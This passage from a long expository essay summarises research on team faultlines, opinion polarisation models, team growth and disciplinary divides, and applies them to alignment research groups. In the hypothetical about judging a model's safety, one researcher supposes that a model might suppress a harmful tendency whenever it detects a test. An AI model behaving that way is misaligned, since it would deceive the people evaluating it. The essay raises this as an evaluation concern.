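| Other mathematician | −0.2 | 1 − (0 + 1.2) ÷ 6 = 0.8 | 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32 |
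| First engineer | 0.2 | 1 − (6 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Second engineer | −0.2 | 1 − (6 + 1.2) ÷ 6 = −0.2 | −0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.08 |

The last column adds up to −0.24. With three contacts, 2C is 6, and dividing by 6 gives a change of −0.04. The final adjustment multiplies this by 1.2 to get −0.048, which moves the mathematician from 0.2 to 0.152.

The two engineers hold exactly the same opinions as the two mathematicians, but they have much less influence on the mathematician who moves first. He ignores the engineer who agrees with him, moves slightly away from the one who doesn't, and moves mainly towards the other mathematician. The mathematicians now average −0.024 while the engineers still average 0, so discipline and opinion, which were uncorrelated, are now correlated. The direction of the correlation is accidental, because the mathematicians' average would have risen instead of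 fallen if the other mathematician had moved first.

Once there is a gap, disagreement strengthens the dislike between the two sides, and that dislike widens the disagreement. Suppose the mathematicians have come to agree on −0.1 and the engineers on 0.1. The weight between the two sides is then −0.1, and a mathematician's next update moves him away from the engineers by 0.006. If the sides have reached −0.5 and 0.5, the weight is −0.5 and the next update moves him by 0.083, about fourteen times as far.

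The crossed team starts with the same four opinions but gradually converges. Any two of its members differ on two attributes, which puts them at a distance of 4. The weight is 0.33 between members who agree and 0.13 between members at 0.2 and −0.2. Both weights are positive, meaning that nobody dislikes anybody, so a member at 0.2 moves towards the rest of the team, to 0.179.

### What happens in a larger team

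The example makes a split in the aligned team very likely. With three attributes and three opinions, people who differ on every attribute cannot have a positive weight between them, even if they agree on everything. Flache and Mäs therefore gave their simulated teams four opinions. People on opposite sides could then like each other if their opinions were less than 1 apart in total.

They simulated teams of 20 with three attributes, each of which divided the team ten against ten. Only the correlation between the attributes varied, from 0 to 1, so every team was equally diverse. Each member started with random opinions that had nothing to do with their attributes. Two random opinions are two-thirds of a point apart on average, and putting that into the equation gives these typical starting weights:

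| Attributes on which two people differ | Average starting weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| One | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.05 |
| Three | −0.24 |

When the attributes correlate perfectly, just over half of the pairs are in the bottom row and the rest are in the top row. When the attributes are uncorrelated, about four pairs in five are in the middle two rows, and only about one in eight is in the bottom row. The few people who dislike each other in that case also have many friends in common, who pull them both back towards the team's average.

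Even when opinions are random and unrelated to attributes, the average opinions of two ten-person subgroups will almost always differ slightly. In a team with a strong faultline, the negative weights can enlarge this chance difference, as in the four-person example.

Flache and Mäs ran 500 simulations at each level of faultline strength. About 98% of the teams reached perfect consensus when attributes were uncorrelated, while nearly all split into two subgroups at opposite ends of the scale when attributes were perfectly correlated. Hardly any team settled between these outcomes, so a stronger faultline mainly raised the probability of a complete split. In a typical run with a correlation of 0.8, the split took about 60 iterations.

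A small amount of hostility was enough to polarise a team. Flache and Mäs counted the strongly negative weights in each simulated team after 250 iterations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect split, polarisation at the end averaged about 0.01 in teams where these made up less than 2.5% of all weights, and 0.997 in teams where they made up more.

How people communicate also matters. In *Extended Flache and Mas (2008) 1.0.0*, a later version of the model, polarisation was higher when members updated their opinions after each two-person conversation than after hearing from everyone. It was lower when members who were close together were more likely to interact.

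### Do people move away from those they dislike?

The split from uncorrelated opinions depends on negative influence. Without it, the engineers in the example would not push the mathematician's opinions away from theirs, and nothing would drive the two sides to opposite extremes. The assumption has two parts, and the first has better evidence. It is that people dislike those who are very different from them, for which Flache and Mäs cited social psychology research on attraction and repulsion. The second is that people change their opinions to become less like those they dislike, for which they cited other models that had assumed much the same thing.

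Takács, Flache and Mäs later tested the second part in two experiments, reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). People moved towards others' opinions, and neither large disagreement nor dislike made them move away. Such experiments are brief, and colleagues who have quarrelled for a year may behave differently. But the 2008 result is best read as showing what negative influence would do if it were common in teams, and there is little reason so far to think it is.

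The two explanations can also be tested against each other in real teams. Flache and Mäs simulated teams whose members spent the first 250 iterations in isolated groups of five and then merged. At most 15% of the teams split when each small group contained similar people, even with the strongest faultline, whereas 46% split perfectly with no faultline when the small groups were random mixtures. A few hostile pairs can be enough to push people in a group of five to extremes, and these people then polarise the full team after the merger.

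Lau and Murnighan's explanation leads to the opposite prediction. If people become more extreme by hearing their own side's arguments, an initial period among similar colleagues should deepen the division, and working in mixed groups should reduce it. Which mechanism is correct therefore matters when deciding who should work together in a team's first weeks.

### Opinions built from arguments

Mäs and colleagues removed negative influence from their later model and had members exchange arguments instead. There are ten arguments for a proposal and ten against it. Each member keeps four in mind at a time, and their opinion is the average of those four, counting arguments for as +1 and arguments against as −1. Someone with three arguments for and one against has an opinion of 0.5.

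In each event, one member hears an argument from another, and if it is new to them, they forget the one they heard longest ago. Suppose two people are both at 0.5, each with three arguments in favour and one against, but their arguments in favour are not all the same. One tells the other a favourable argument they don't have, and it replaces the listener's oldest argument, which is the one against. The listener now has four arguments in favour and moves to 1. They have become more extreme by talking to someone who already agreed with them, without either person disliking anyone or rejecting an argument.

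Members choose whom to listen to by similarity:

pⱼ = (simᵢⱼ)ʰ ÷ Σ (simᵢⱼ)ʰ

The sum in the denominator runs over all of i's colleagues. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and combines three attributes with the opinion. The exponent h sets the strength of homophily. Mäs and colleagues varied h from 1 to 5 and also varied how closely opinions matched attributes at the start.

With a perfect faultline, the chance of a permanent split depended heavily on both the strength of homophily and how closely opinions initially matched attributes. Under the strongest homophily, 49.6% of teams split permanently when opinions started out closely matched to attributes, but only 1% did when they started out unrelated. Under the weakest homophily, only 2.6% split even when opinions started out closely matched. In the earlier model, nearly every team with a perfect faultline split even when opinions started out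 unrelated to attributes.

A research group may well meet the first of these conditions. People often choose their work because of what they already believe about the problem, so their opinions and training could already be correlated when they are hired. If that is true of alignment researchers, their groups could polarise through argument alone, and it would matter less whether negative influence is real.

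### How bridging members restore agreement

Mäs and colleagues ran 75,000 simulations of teams with bridging members, and every team eventually reached consensus. In one typical run, a team of 20 with three bridging members had split completely by event 705. The two sides stayed far apart until around event 11,750, when a bridging member picked up an argument that changed his opinion. The argument spread through his subgroup, and most of the disagreement was gone by event 14,570. The team didn't reach full agreement, with everyone relying on the same four arguments, until event 46,700.

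The similarity formula helps explain the long wait. With three attributes, a bridging member shares two with one side and one with the other. Suppose he also holds the opinion of the closer side, and the other side holds the opposite one. His similarity is then 0.75 to a typical member of the closer side and 0.25 to a typical member of the other. When h is 5, he is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely to listen to any given person on the closer side as to one on the other side, so arguments rarely pass between the sides.

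The model's rules guarantee the 75,000 agreements, so they are less impressive than they sound. A simulation can stop only at perfect consensus or at a perfect split in which the two sides have nothing in common. A team with a bridging member cannot split this completely, so its members keep exchanging arguments until they reach consensus. The simulations are more informative about how long this takes and how divided the team becomes before it agrees.

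Mäs and colleagues declined to convert events into days. As a rough estimate, if each of the 20 members heard five arguments a day from colleagues, the split in the typical run would last about 110 working days, or five months, and full agreement would take nearly two years. A team with a deadline would have to make its decisions while still divided.

The model also leaves out the sense of "us" and "them" that activation is supposed to create. Members who identify strongly with their own side may ignore the other side's arguments, or distrust a bridging colleague who doesn't fully belong to either. Mäs and colleagues think this would delay agreement but not prevent it, because the sides would stay connected unless bridging members were completely excluded.

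That seems too optimistic, because people can keep talking and still not be persuaded. When the researchers changed the rules so that members tended to forget arguments against their current opinion, this bias became a separate source of polarisation. An argument that a bridging member carries to the other side will change little if the people there forget it before passing it on.

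## What happens to the dividing lines as a team grows

The simulated teams in the previous section kept the same members throughout. Real teams hire people, and each hire can strengthen or weaken a faultline. As a team grows, its members also know less about one another, so they rely more on visible categories. None of the research below covers alignment groups, though some covers scientists.

### More colleagues than anyone can keep up with

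A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 pairs in a team of 6, 66 in a team of 12 and 276 in a team of 24. The working day doesn't get longer as the team grows, so each member ends up dealing with a smaller share of the team.

Barboni, Bohsali and Giannone (2026), in *Scaling Up, Splitting Apart*, tested the effect of team size with a randomised trial in rural India. They placed 1,582 women in 206 new soap-making teams of 5, 8 or 12, and asked each woman which teammates she talked to, met and consulted about production. The larger teams produced less per person and tended to break into subgroups with few links between them. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that a member's effective circle of contacts grew only from 2.09 in teams of 5 to 2.40 in teams of 12. Large teams broke up less if their members began with more education, business experience and access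 to phones.

Team sizes were assigned at random, so the result can't come from different kinds of people choosing large teams. But every team started at its full size, so the trial compares large teams with small ones and does not follow any team as it grows. Teams can also fragment like this without a faultline, because members run out of time for one another. Homophily makes a faultline matter more in a large team, since people who can keep up with only a few colleagues tend to choose similar ones.

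Suppose a team of 12 doubles to 24 in a year. Of the 276 possible pairs, 66 are two original members, 66 are two newcomers, and 144, more than half, are one of each. If the newcomers trained together before they arrived, any two people who already know each other are on the same side of the line between old and new members.

### What one hire does to the faultline

The aligned team from the worked example has two longer-serving mathematicians in office A (000, 000) and two newer engineers in office B (111, 111). Its Fau, the share of the variation that the best two-way split accounts for, is 1.00.

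If the fifth person is another new engineer in office B (111), Fau stays at 1.00, because one split still explains all the variation. The engineers now outnumber the mathematicians three to two, but the formula does not account for that.

Suppose instead that the group hires a mathematician and gives her a desk in office A (010). She shares her training and office with the older mathematicians, and her hiring date with the engineers. Each attribute now divides the team three to two and contributes 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.2 to the total sum of squares, so the total is 3.6.

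The best split puts her with the other mathematicians. It accounts for all the variation in training and in office (1.2 each). On hiring date, her side averages 1/3, the engineers average 1 and the whole team averages 0.6, so the split accounts for only 3 × (1/3 − 0.6)² + 2 × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.53. The three contributions total 2.93, so Fau is 2.93 ÷ 3.6 = 0.81.

The average silhouette width falls to 0.80, and the division with this score puts the new mathematician in a subgroup of her own. She may become a bridge between the two sides, or she may be lonely. The difference matters because, in the model by Mäs and colleagues, divided teams reunited through bridging members.

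### Hiring in batches

Growth adds date of joining to the attributes that can divide a team. Four mathematicians who found a group together in office A have no faultline, because they share a discipline, an office and a joining date. If they then hire four engineers at once and put them in office B, the group has a Fau of 1.00.

They could instead hire two mathematicians and two engineers and put one of each in each office (010, 011, 110, 111). This weakens the dividing line, with Fau at 0.60. The best split is still between the founders and the newcomers, because the newcomers all arrived together and only they include any engineers or anyone in office B.

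A manager can create the same alignment without meaning to. CCL's *Overcoming Faultlines in Teams* (2022), a short guide for managers, gives the example of a team whose new hires all work remotely while its longer-serving members work in the office. New hires from a single training programme would probably have even more in common, including methods, teachers and friends.

People can start to treat a newcomer differently within minutes. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, describes a 2026 experiment by Sydney Phlegar and colleagues in which two people chatted online for five minutes while a third, the newcomer, watched a nature video. All three then had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. The information they shared made the best applicant look like the worst, and one person also had facts that corrected this impression. Across 370 teams, 28.7% chose the right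 applicant when one of the original pair had those facts, but only 15% did when the newcomer had them.

That result is discouraging for a group that hires people for what they know. Telling the team that the person with the facts had scored well on a fake test of insight made no detectable difference. However, the researchers ran no teams without the five-minute chat, so they could not show that the chat caused the gap. Each team also had only one newcomer, so the study cannot separate the effect of being new from the effect of being the odd one out.

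A newcomer can help even if the group doesn't adopt their ideas. Silicon Canals also describes a 2009 experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale, in which every four-person group received a newcomer. Groups with a newcomer from outside their social group performed better than groups with one from inside it, although they were less confident and thought they had worked together less well. The gain probably came from a change in how everyone handled what they already knew, since it did not come from new ideas the outsider brought.

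### How a team's first members shape later hiring

Existing members usually have a say in who joins. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics*, modelled a team that makes predictions and adds one person at a time. Its members are of two types, A and B, who rely on different information, so a mixed team predicts better than a uniform one. The team admits a candidate only if doing so lowers this cost:

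cost = λ × disagreement among members + (1 − λ) × the team's prediction error

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much members mind disagreement. If λ is 0, the team reaches the most accurate mix of types wherever it starts. If λ is 1, only the type that is already in the majority can add members. At every value in between, even a small one, some teams stop growing before they reach the most accurate mix. Others move away from it because the majority keeps adding its own type to reduce the minority's influence.

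The way the team combines opinions explains part of this. A subgroup of m people has a weight of m^α in the team's prediction. When α is 1, the team takes a simple average, and as α rises, it comes closer to majority rule. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the model with α = 5. In a team of four As, the first B would have a weight of 1 against 4⁵ = 1,024, or about 0.1% of the decision. The team would gain almost no accuracy from hiring that person, who would also disagree with everyone. But if the team already had three Bs, they would have a weight of 3⁵ = 243, or 19%, and a fourth would give the two types equal weight.

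Whether growth improves the mix can therefore depend on the first few hires. In the researchers' example λ is only 0.025, so members care far more about accuracy than about agreement, yet some teams still drift towards uniformity. The model also assumes that members can tell exactly how much more accurate a candidate would make the team. A real research group has to guess, and if it underestimates the value of an unfamiliar approach, it has even less reason to hire someone who uses it.

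### Where the new people sit

A growing team often opens a second office. Polzer, Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2006), in *Extending the Faultline Model to Geographically Dispersed Teams*, studied 45 six-person teams of graduate students from 14 schools in ten countries. Teams split evenly between two sites had the most conflict and the least trust, followed by teams split evenly among three. Teams whose members were all in different places had the least conflict and the most trust, so distance alone can't have caused the trouble. The divisions were sharper if everyone at a site had the same nationality, as faultline theory predicts when two attributes coincide.

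All the sites in a given team were the same size, which is unusual in practice. O'Leary and Mortensen (2008), in *Friends and Enemies Within*, cite data from two large American companies in which 59% and 90% of the dispersed teams had sites of unequal size. They studied 62 six-person teams of undergraduates at one university in the United States and one in Canada. The teams had just over three weeks to write a report. Some had all six members at one university, and the others were split five and one, four and two, or three and three. The researchers mostly succeeded in keeping gender, nationality and other attributes from coinciding with location.

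| Average rating by members | No subgroups (6–0 and 5–1 teams) | Two subgroups (4–2 and 3–3 teams) | Sites with three or four members | Sites with two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the team (1 to 6) | 3.75 | 3.03 | 3.15 | 2.32 |
| Knowing and trusting who knows what (1 to 5) | 3.79 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 |
| Conflict (1 to 5) | 1.76 | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.53 |
| Coordination problems (1 to 5) | 2.51 | 2.94 | 2.87 | 3.39 |

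The last two columns cover only the teams with two subgroups, and show how people at the larger and smaller sites rated them.

Teams with one isolated member did about as well as teams that were all in one place. The other five members rated the isolated member's contribution and influence about as highly as anyone else's, which suggests they weren't succeeding by ignoring that person. One student said that having a distant teammate forced the rest to be more explicit about how they would work together.

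People in pairs felt less close to the team than people at larger sites did, and had a poorer sense of who knew what. One member of a pair said that the four people at the other site had threatened to outvote the pair on several key decisions. The difference in coordination problems was borderline significant, and the difference in conflict could easily be due to chance. O'Leary and Mortensen are therefore wrong to state in their abstract that members of the smaller subgroup did significantly worse on all four measures.

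If these results carry over to a growing team, its second hire at a new site may be riskier than its first. One distant person has no local colleagues and so has to deal with the main office, whereas two can form a subgroup and are still easy to outvote. But the study compared different teams of a fixed size rather than following teams as they changed, and only 11 of its teams were split four–two. The researchers also chose not to grade the students' reports, so they could not tell whether the unhappier teams did worse work. The students who were the only team member at their site were also in that position for just three weeks, which is very different from spending years there.

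Fau could not have predicted any of these differences because, when computed from location alone, it is 1.00 for every team with two sites, whether the members split five and one or three and three. An analyst who uses Fau on a growing team should also record the size of each subgroup.

### Dividing lines across a whole organisation

In a large enough organisation, people share a demographic subgroup with colleagues they have never met. Leicht-Deobald, Huettermann and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Demographic Faultlines*, looked for such subgroups among 5,495 employees of 82 German firms, each with fewer than 250 staff. Using the silhouette method with age and gender, they found an average of 4.67 subgroups per firm. One firm of 35 people had three subgroups: younger women, younger men, and men in their forties. Another, with 113 people, had six. A growing organisation may therefore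 gain subgroups instead of becoming two larger halves.

The strength of a firm's faultline had almost no overall correlation with how strongly its employees identified with the firm (−0.09), but the relationship varied with how widely the members of each subgroup were spread across departments. In firms with stronger faultlines, employees identified less with the firm if subgroup members mostly worked in the same department, and more if they worked in many departments. The standardised slopes were −0.31 for firms one standard deviation below the average spread and 0.39 for firms one standard deviation above it.

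Department is a cross-cutting attribute here. A firm's younger women may meet one another in several departments and feel at home in the firm as a whole, whereas the members of a subgroup that makes up a whole department have less reason to look beyond it. A growing research organisation could likewise spread each cohort of recruits across its teams.

The effect is modest, though. The link between faultline strength and identification was clearly negative in 16 firms and clearly positive in 14. In the other 52, it could have been zero. The researchers measured faultlines and identification at about the same time, so they could not show which came first. Stronger faultlines also went with more innovation, as rated by top managers, even after the researchers controlled for identification. This does not fit the idea that faultlines are generally harmful.

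Larger firms had slightly weaker faultlines (a correlation of −0.26), and so did older ones (−0.33). This is some evidence that divisions by age and gender weaken as an organisation grows. But it comes from comparing large firms with small ones rather than following firms as they grew, and part of the correlation with size may be a statistical artefact, because small groups are more likely to fall into neat clusters by chance.

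People may still associate mostly within their own subgroups when faultlines are weaker. Lawrence and Zyphur, who proposed the hidden-class measure of faultlines, studied 358 managers at a utility company with more than 9,000 employees. Managers had more ties within their own demographic subgroup than outside it.

### Whether varied groups gain less from extra people

The closest evidence on research groups comes from Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*. They studied 549 research groups, comparing each group's publications and citations before its project began with those 5 to 9 years later. Larger groups produced more in total, but the gain from each additional member was smaller in groups that spanned more disciplines or more institutions. They argue that differences weaken members' identification with the group, and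 that large groups depend more on this identification because they are harder to motivate and coordinate.

This fits faultline theory but doesn't test it, because the study did not measure whether discipline and institution coincided. Growth also brings some loss whatever the mix of people. In a study of 398 heads of life-science groups in the United Kingdom, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015, *Research groups*) found that groups twice as large had less than twice the output.

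Comparing large groups with small ones is a poor way to learn what happens as a group grows. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, reviewed the evidence on the size of science teams and found no experiments on it. Larger teams published more, but their members reported worse coordination. Many of the studies count only a paper's listed authors as the team, which leaves out anyone who left before publication. Cummings gives a hypothetical example in which a paper has five authors but nine people were on the team at some point. Successful teams may also attract more people, so success could be a cause of team size as well as a result of it.

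### Whether old divisions fade or harden

Lau and Murnighan expected a quiet faultline to weaken as members got to know one another. In *Toward A Temporal Theory of Faultlines and Subgroup Entrenchment*, Meister, Thatcher and colleagues (2020) theorized how divisions can instead become established. They say subgroups are entrenched when members agree that strong, stable subgroups exist and agree on who belongs to each. Entrenchment depends on the group's history, including how long its divisions have lasted and the order in which they arose.

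Entrenchment is therefore separate from faultline strength, and the two can change at different speeds. When the group of four hires the new mathematician, its Fau falls to 0.81 on the day she arrives. But if everyone already talks about "the engineers" as a bloc that votes together, that habit may last for years.

The 1998 prediction has some support. *The preventative benefit of group diversification on group performance decline* (Li, Shemla and Wegge, 2021) reviews studies in which diverse groups at first did worse than uniform ones, then caught up with or overtook them. The usual explanation is similar to Lau and Murnighan's. This doesn't rule out entrenchment, which concerns divisions that members have already noticed and agreed on, whereas Lau and Murnighan described divisions that stay dormant. To determine which account applies, researchers would have to record whether a division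 had already caused trouble.

Lau and Murnighan relied on members getting to know one another over time, and growth also interrupts that process. The groups in those earlier studies kept the same members, but in the team that doubles from 12 to 24, members have to start again with most of their colleagues. Newcomers haven't taken part in the old quarrels, so they might weaken an entrenched division. But a new engineer who joins the engineers' office and reports to an engineer may learn in her first week which side she is on.

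Very few studies have followed real teams as their membership changed. Li and colleagues describe research on diversity as almost entirely about groups with fixed membership. Their own study followed 279 sales groups (3,277 people) at a German financial consulting company from 2004 to 2008, while members joined and left. A change in the law had forced the company to withdraw its star product. Groups that became more varied in gender and length of service lost less of their performance than other groups, but this benefit was smaller in groups that also grew.

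The researchers suggest that new differences kept prompting members to share what they knew, and that a larger group finds it harder to adapt. They did not measure information sharing, so this explanation is untested. They also analysed gender and length of service separately, so the study does not show whether the new members created a faultline by differing from the old ones on both.

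## When the dividing line is a discipline

Fau and the average silhouette width treat a difference in training the same way as a difference in age or sex, but the people in a team may not. A mathematician and an engineer each know things the other needs, which gives them a reason to talk that a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same job don't have. But people can also identify with their discipline much as they do with their nationality, and then a split by training could do the same damage as a split by nationality. The evidence on this comes from companies, student projects and science teams, and none of it covers alignment researchers.

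### Identity, resources and knowledge

Carton and Cummings (2012), in *A Theory of Subgroups in Work Teams*, argued that identity, resources and knowledge underlie subgroups. They had developed much of this argument in a conference paper, *A Faultline-Based Model of Team Leadership* (2009), which describes how each kind of subgroup should behave and which mix of people would divide a team most sharply.

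| Basis of the subgroup | What its members share | What goes wrong between subgroups | Sharpest division of a six-person team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A trait tied to who they are, such as age | Members favour their own side | Two groups of three, at opposite extremes |
| Resources | Control over something scarce, or the lack of it | One side tries to dominate the other | A small group with nearly everything and a larger one with very little |
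| Knowledge | A background and a way of thinking about the work | Members struggle to use what the others know | Three pairs, each with its own expertise |

Lau and Murnighan expected subgroups to form most readily at moderate levels of diversity. Carton and Cummings accept this only for subgroups based on knowledge. If a team of six goes from one discipline to three, with two people in each, its Blau index of diversity rises from 0 to 0.67 and it gains three subgroups. At six disciplines, the index rises to 0.83, but the subgroups disappear because no two members share a discipline.

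For identity, they expect the risk of a split to keep rising as the two sides get further apart. Resources fall somewhere in between. A split becomes more likely as fewer people control more of the budget, but only until one person controls all of it, because one person can't form a subgroup.

The same people can divide over more than one of these things. The older mathematicians and newer engineers in an earlier example differed in training, but they were quarrelling over a resource, the computing budget. Learning more about each other's methods would not have settled the dispute. You therefore can't tell what kind of subgroups a team has from its members' degrees alone.

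### Two subgroups or three

Carton and Cummings (2013), in *The Impact of Subgroup Type and Subgroup Configurational Properties*, tested their ideas about identity and knowledge on 326 work teams in a multinational organisation. They developed and validated an algorithm that counts a team's subgroups and compares their sizes, which Fau can't do.

Teams performed worst when they had two identity-based subgroups. By contrast, teams with three or more knowledge-based subgroups performed better than teams with two, which in turn performed better than teams with one or none. Teams also did better when their identity-based subgroups were unequal in size and when their knowledge-based subgroups were equal in size.

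The difference has plausible explanations. When a team splits into two equal subgroups with different identities, each has one rival and neither can win a vote, but a third subgroup gives everyone a possible ally. When subgroups differ in knowledge, each further specialism adds information that the team didn't have, and if the specialisms are equal in size, none can outvote another.

The result on unequal identity-based subgroups is about the performance of the whole team. The minority may still feel less close to the team, as the outnumbered pairs did in the student teams split between two universities. A field study is also limited in what it can show about cause. Teams with several specialisms probably do different work from teams with one, which could explain some of the difference in performance.

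If the results carry over, an alignment group with equal numbers of people in interpretability, evaluations and theory has a good arrangement, so long as the three subgroups differ only in what they know. If the same people came to see themselves as divided into theorists and everyone else, the group would have two identity-based subgroups, which is the worst number to have.

### Whether a split by training helps

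In theory, training should divide a team just as age does, because people can sort themselves into categories by any difference they notice, including their degrees. *Primary health care team faultlines and team performance* therefore predicts that information-based faultlines, which follow attributes such as education and functional background, will harm a team. Once subgroups form, members find it harder to accept information from other subgroups, and settling disputes takes time away from patients.

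Bezrukova and colleagues expected the opposite in their study of 76 company workgroups. They predicted harm only from faultlines based on age and gender, which they call social-category faultlines. They argued that people react badly when someone violates their expectations, but already expect a colleague with different schooling and experience to see things differently. The disagreement seems normal, so people are more willing to make use of it.

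The results for individuals partly fit this. Members of groups with strong information-based faultlines had high performance ratings, while members of groups with strong social-category faultlines had low bonuses. However, the benefit of an information-based faultline reversed when the two sides were far apart. A group may therefore benefit from a division between people with somewhat different experience but be harmed by one between novices and veterans.

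The groups with strong social-category faultlines also had less conflict over the work, which in turn was associated with low bonuses. This is surprising if faultlines do harm by starting arguments. Like the Brazilian bank teams, these groups may have had disagreements that nobody voiced.

Bezrukova and colleagues also found that people performed better in groups with a strong sense of shared identity. In a later study, published in *Organization Science* in 2009, they measured the performance of the whole group and tested whether team identification changed the effect of a faultline. The advantage of information-based faultlines in individual ratings did not carry over to group performance. Part of the reason may be that a manager can rate every specialist highly for specialist work even if the group never combines that work.

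Neither analysis isolates the subject people trained in. *The Consequences of Educational Specialty and Nationality Faultlines for Project Teams* (Jiang, Jackson and colleagues, 2012) examined this in 308 people across 50 student project teams. Teams with stronger faultlines by educational specialty shared less information about the task, and those with stronger faultlines by nationality socialised less outside the task.

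The two kinds of faultline seem to work differently, but a disciplinary one can still harm a team. A mix of training is supposed to benefit a team because people share what they know, but these students shared least where the disciplinary faultline was strongest. Teams that shared more performed better. More sharing also went with greater awareness of identity, so a team might exchange information well while its members become more conscious of who belongs to which group.

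This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that several knowledge-based subgroups help. Carton and Cummings counted subgroups, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly the team divided. A team can have three specialisms and only a weak faultline if members with different specialisms have other things in common. Employees may also have had longer than students to find out who knows what.

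It may also matter whether the variety is between people or within each person. *Comparing alternative conceptualizations of functional diversity in management teams* examined both in a sample of teams that ran business units. Teams with a wider mix of specialists shared less information and performed worse, while teams whose individual members had broader experience shared more and performed better. If this holds for researchers, a group gains more from an engineer who has also done some mathematics than from a second pure specialist. That engineer could also be a bridging member like those who reunited the simulated teams.

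The best-known case for subgroups is Gibson and Vermeulen (2003). Using data on 156 teams, *A healthy divide* argues that moderately strong subgroups can encourage learning behaviour, defined as a cycle of experimenting, discussing the results and recording what the team has learned. If team members have nothing in common, someone with an unusual opinion has to object alone, while even one like-minded colleague makes it easier to speak. If the subgroups become too strong, though, people may take their objections only to their own side.

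Gibson and Vermeulen define subgroup strength as overlap on several demographic characteristics, so their argument isn't specifically about disciplines. They also propose that the effects of organisational features, such as how much authority a team has or whether it has a system for storing knowledge, depend on how strong the team's subgroups are. A policy that helps an undivided team may therefore do nothing for a divided one, or harm it.

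### Three meanings of a safe model

In the differences in knowledge discussed so far, one person has information another lacks, and the mathematician can fix that by explaining a theorem. The problem is harder when people on the same team define the task differently. Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational Gaps, Information Processing, and Conflict in Functionally Diverse Teams*, called this a representational gap and argued that it is likely to create conflict because teammates are trying to solve essentially incompatible problems.

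*Bridging representational gaps through identification* (Wudaru and Prencipe, 2026) describes a problem representation as a person's mental map of a task. It includes the goal, the possible solutions, the actions that might lead to them, and the causes and effects that connect all of these. Two people with different maps can each work competently and still hinder each other.

Suppose that a mathematician, an experimenter who studies models' internal workings and a tester have to decide whether a new model is safe.

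| Researcher | What "the model is safe" means | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | No input of a specified kind can make the model cause harm | A proof that covers more inputs or needs fewer assumptions |
| Experimenter | The model has no internal mechanism that would produce harmful behaviour | Finding such a mechanism and showing that the behaviour stops without it |
| Tester | Harmful behaviour is rare enough in realistic use | More realistic tests, with fewer failures |

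The tester now runs 3,000 independent trials, and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. If the true rate of harmful behaviour were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.001, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, which she considers a good result for a month's work.

The mathematician replies that the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as hers, and he worries about inputs nobody has thought to try. The experimenter points out that the model might have a harmful tendency and suppress it whenever it detects a test. All three accept the figure of one in a thousand, but they still disagree about whether the group has made progress.

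More of the same evidence won't help much. If the tester runs 30,000 trials without a failure, the bound falls to one in ten thousand, which is ten times better by her definition but hardly better by the other two. The three may also base their definitions on different threat models, in which case they disagree about what the danger is as well as how to check for it.

People often don't recognise a gap like this. Wudaru and Prencipe say that team members tend to blame a disagreement on the other person's character or motives. The tester decides that the mathematician doesn't care about anything practical, and the mathematician decides that the tester is careless. Such gaps can stay hidden until people get frustrated, and they are widest when teammates have no history together, face a new kind of problem or are short of time. These conditions are all common in fast-growing research groups.

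*Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* (2024) describes two laboratory studies of teams with representational gaps. The gaps damaged verbal and non-verbal communication and increased relationship conflict. This conflict helped explain why the teams performed worse. The gaps hurt performance over and above any effect of differences in how people thought. This supports the distinction between knowing different things and trying to solve different problems, since a team can make use of the first more easily than the second.

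Some of the conflict may still be useful. strategy+business' *Conflict May Enhance Team Performance* summarises a 2008 working paper by Weingart, Todorova and Cronin, who studied 21 teams of design, engineering and MBA students and found that conflict could improve performance and creativity. This fits the laboratory studies if arguments about ideas help while personal friction hurts, but 21 teams are too few to establish that.

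### Understanding without agreement

The three researchers may be able to work together without first settling on one definition of safety. Cronin, Bezrukova and colleagues (2011), in *Subgroups within a team*, tested whether something less demanding than agreement would be enough. They studied 64 teams of MBA students and measured cognitive integration, or how well teammates have learned to understand how the others interpret things. They also measured affective integration, or how good teammates think their relationships with one another are.

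According to Fradera (2011), in *Why do subgroups emerge?*, the study's 321 students worked in teams of five or six on a 14-week business simulation. The researchers surveyed them about three weeks before the end and again at the end, asking among other things whether their team had formed subgroups. They measured performance by the simulated company's final earnings, which is a strength because students who disliked their team could not lower that figure through their survey answers.

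Teams performed worse when subgroups emerged, but the drop was smaller in teams with good cognitive integration. Affective integration was also worse in teams with subgroups. Their members liked and trusted one another less, and this helped to explain why they were less satisfied. Students with worse relationships were also more likely to form subgroups later, and more definite subgroups then made their relationships even worse.

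Fradera describes cognitive integration as sharing a framework for looking at the world, but Cronin and colleagues ask only that people understand one another's frameworks. Under the second definition, the tester can understand why the mathematician wants a proof without wanting one herself, and the group can keep both approaches. Wudaru and Prencipe add that understanding a viewpoint doesn't imply agreeing with it, so cognitive integration can't close a representational gap by itself. Two people who understand each other may still want to spend the same money on different projects.

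More capable teams may both understand one another better and run a better company, so the study doesn't show that a group could improve its results by teaching people about one another's frameworks. The simulation also had a built-in measure of success, the company's earnings, which all the students could look at however differently they saw the business. The three safety researchers disagree about what they should be measuring, which could make cognitive integration more valuable to them or harder to achieve.

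### Disciplines in science teams

Scientists who work across disciplines are a closer comparison. According to *Overcoming disciplinary divides in scientific collaboration*, there is robust evidence that collaborations across disciplines, institutions and places are more productive and have more impact, although their members find it harder to combine what they know. The difficulty can be social as well as technical. Social scientists and engineers can have different norms for how a team should interact, so they may disagree about how well the same collaboration is going.

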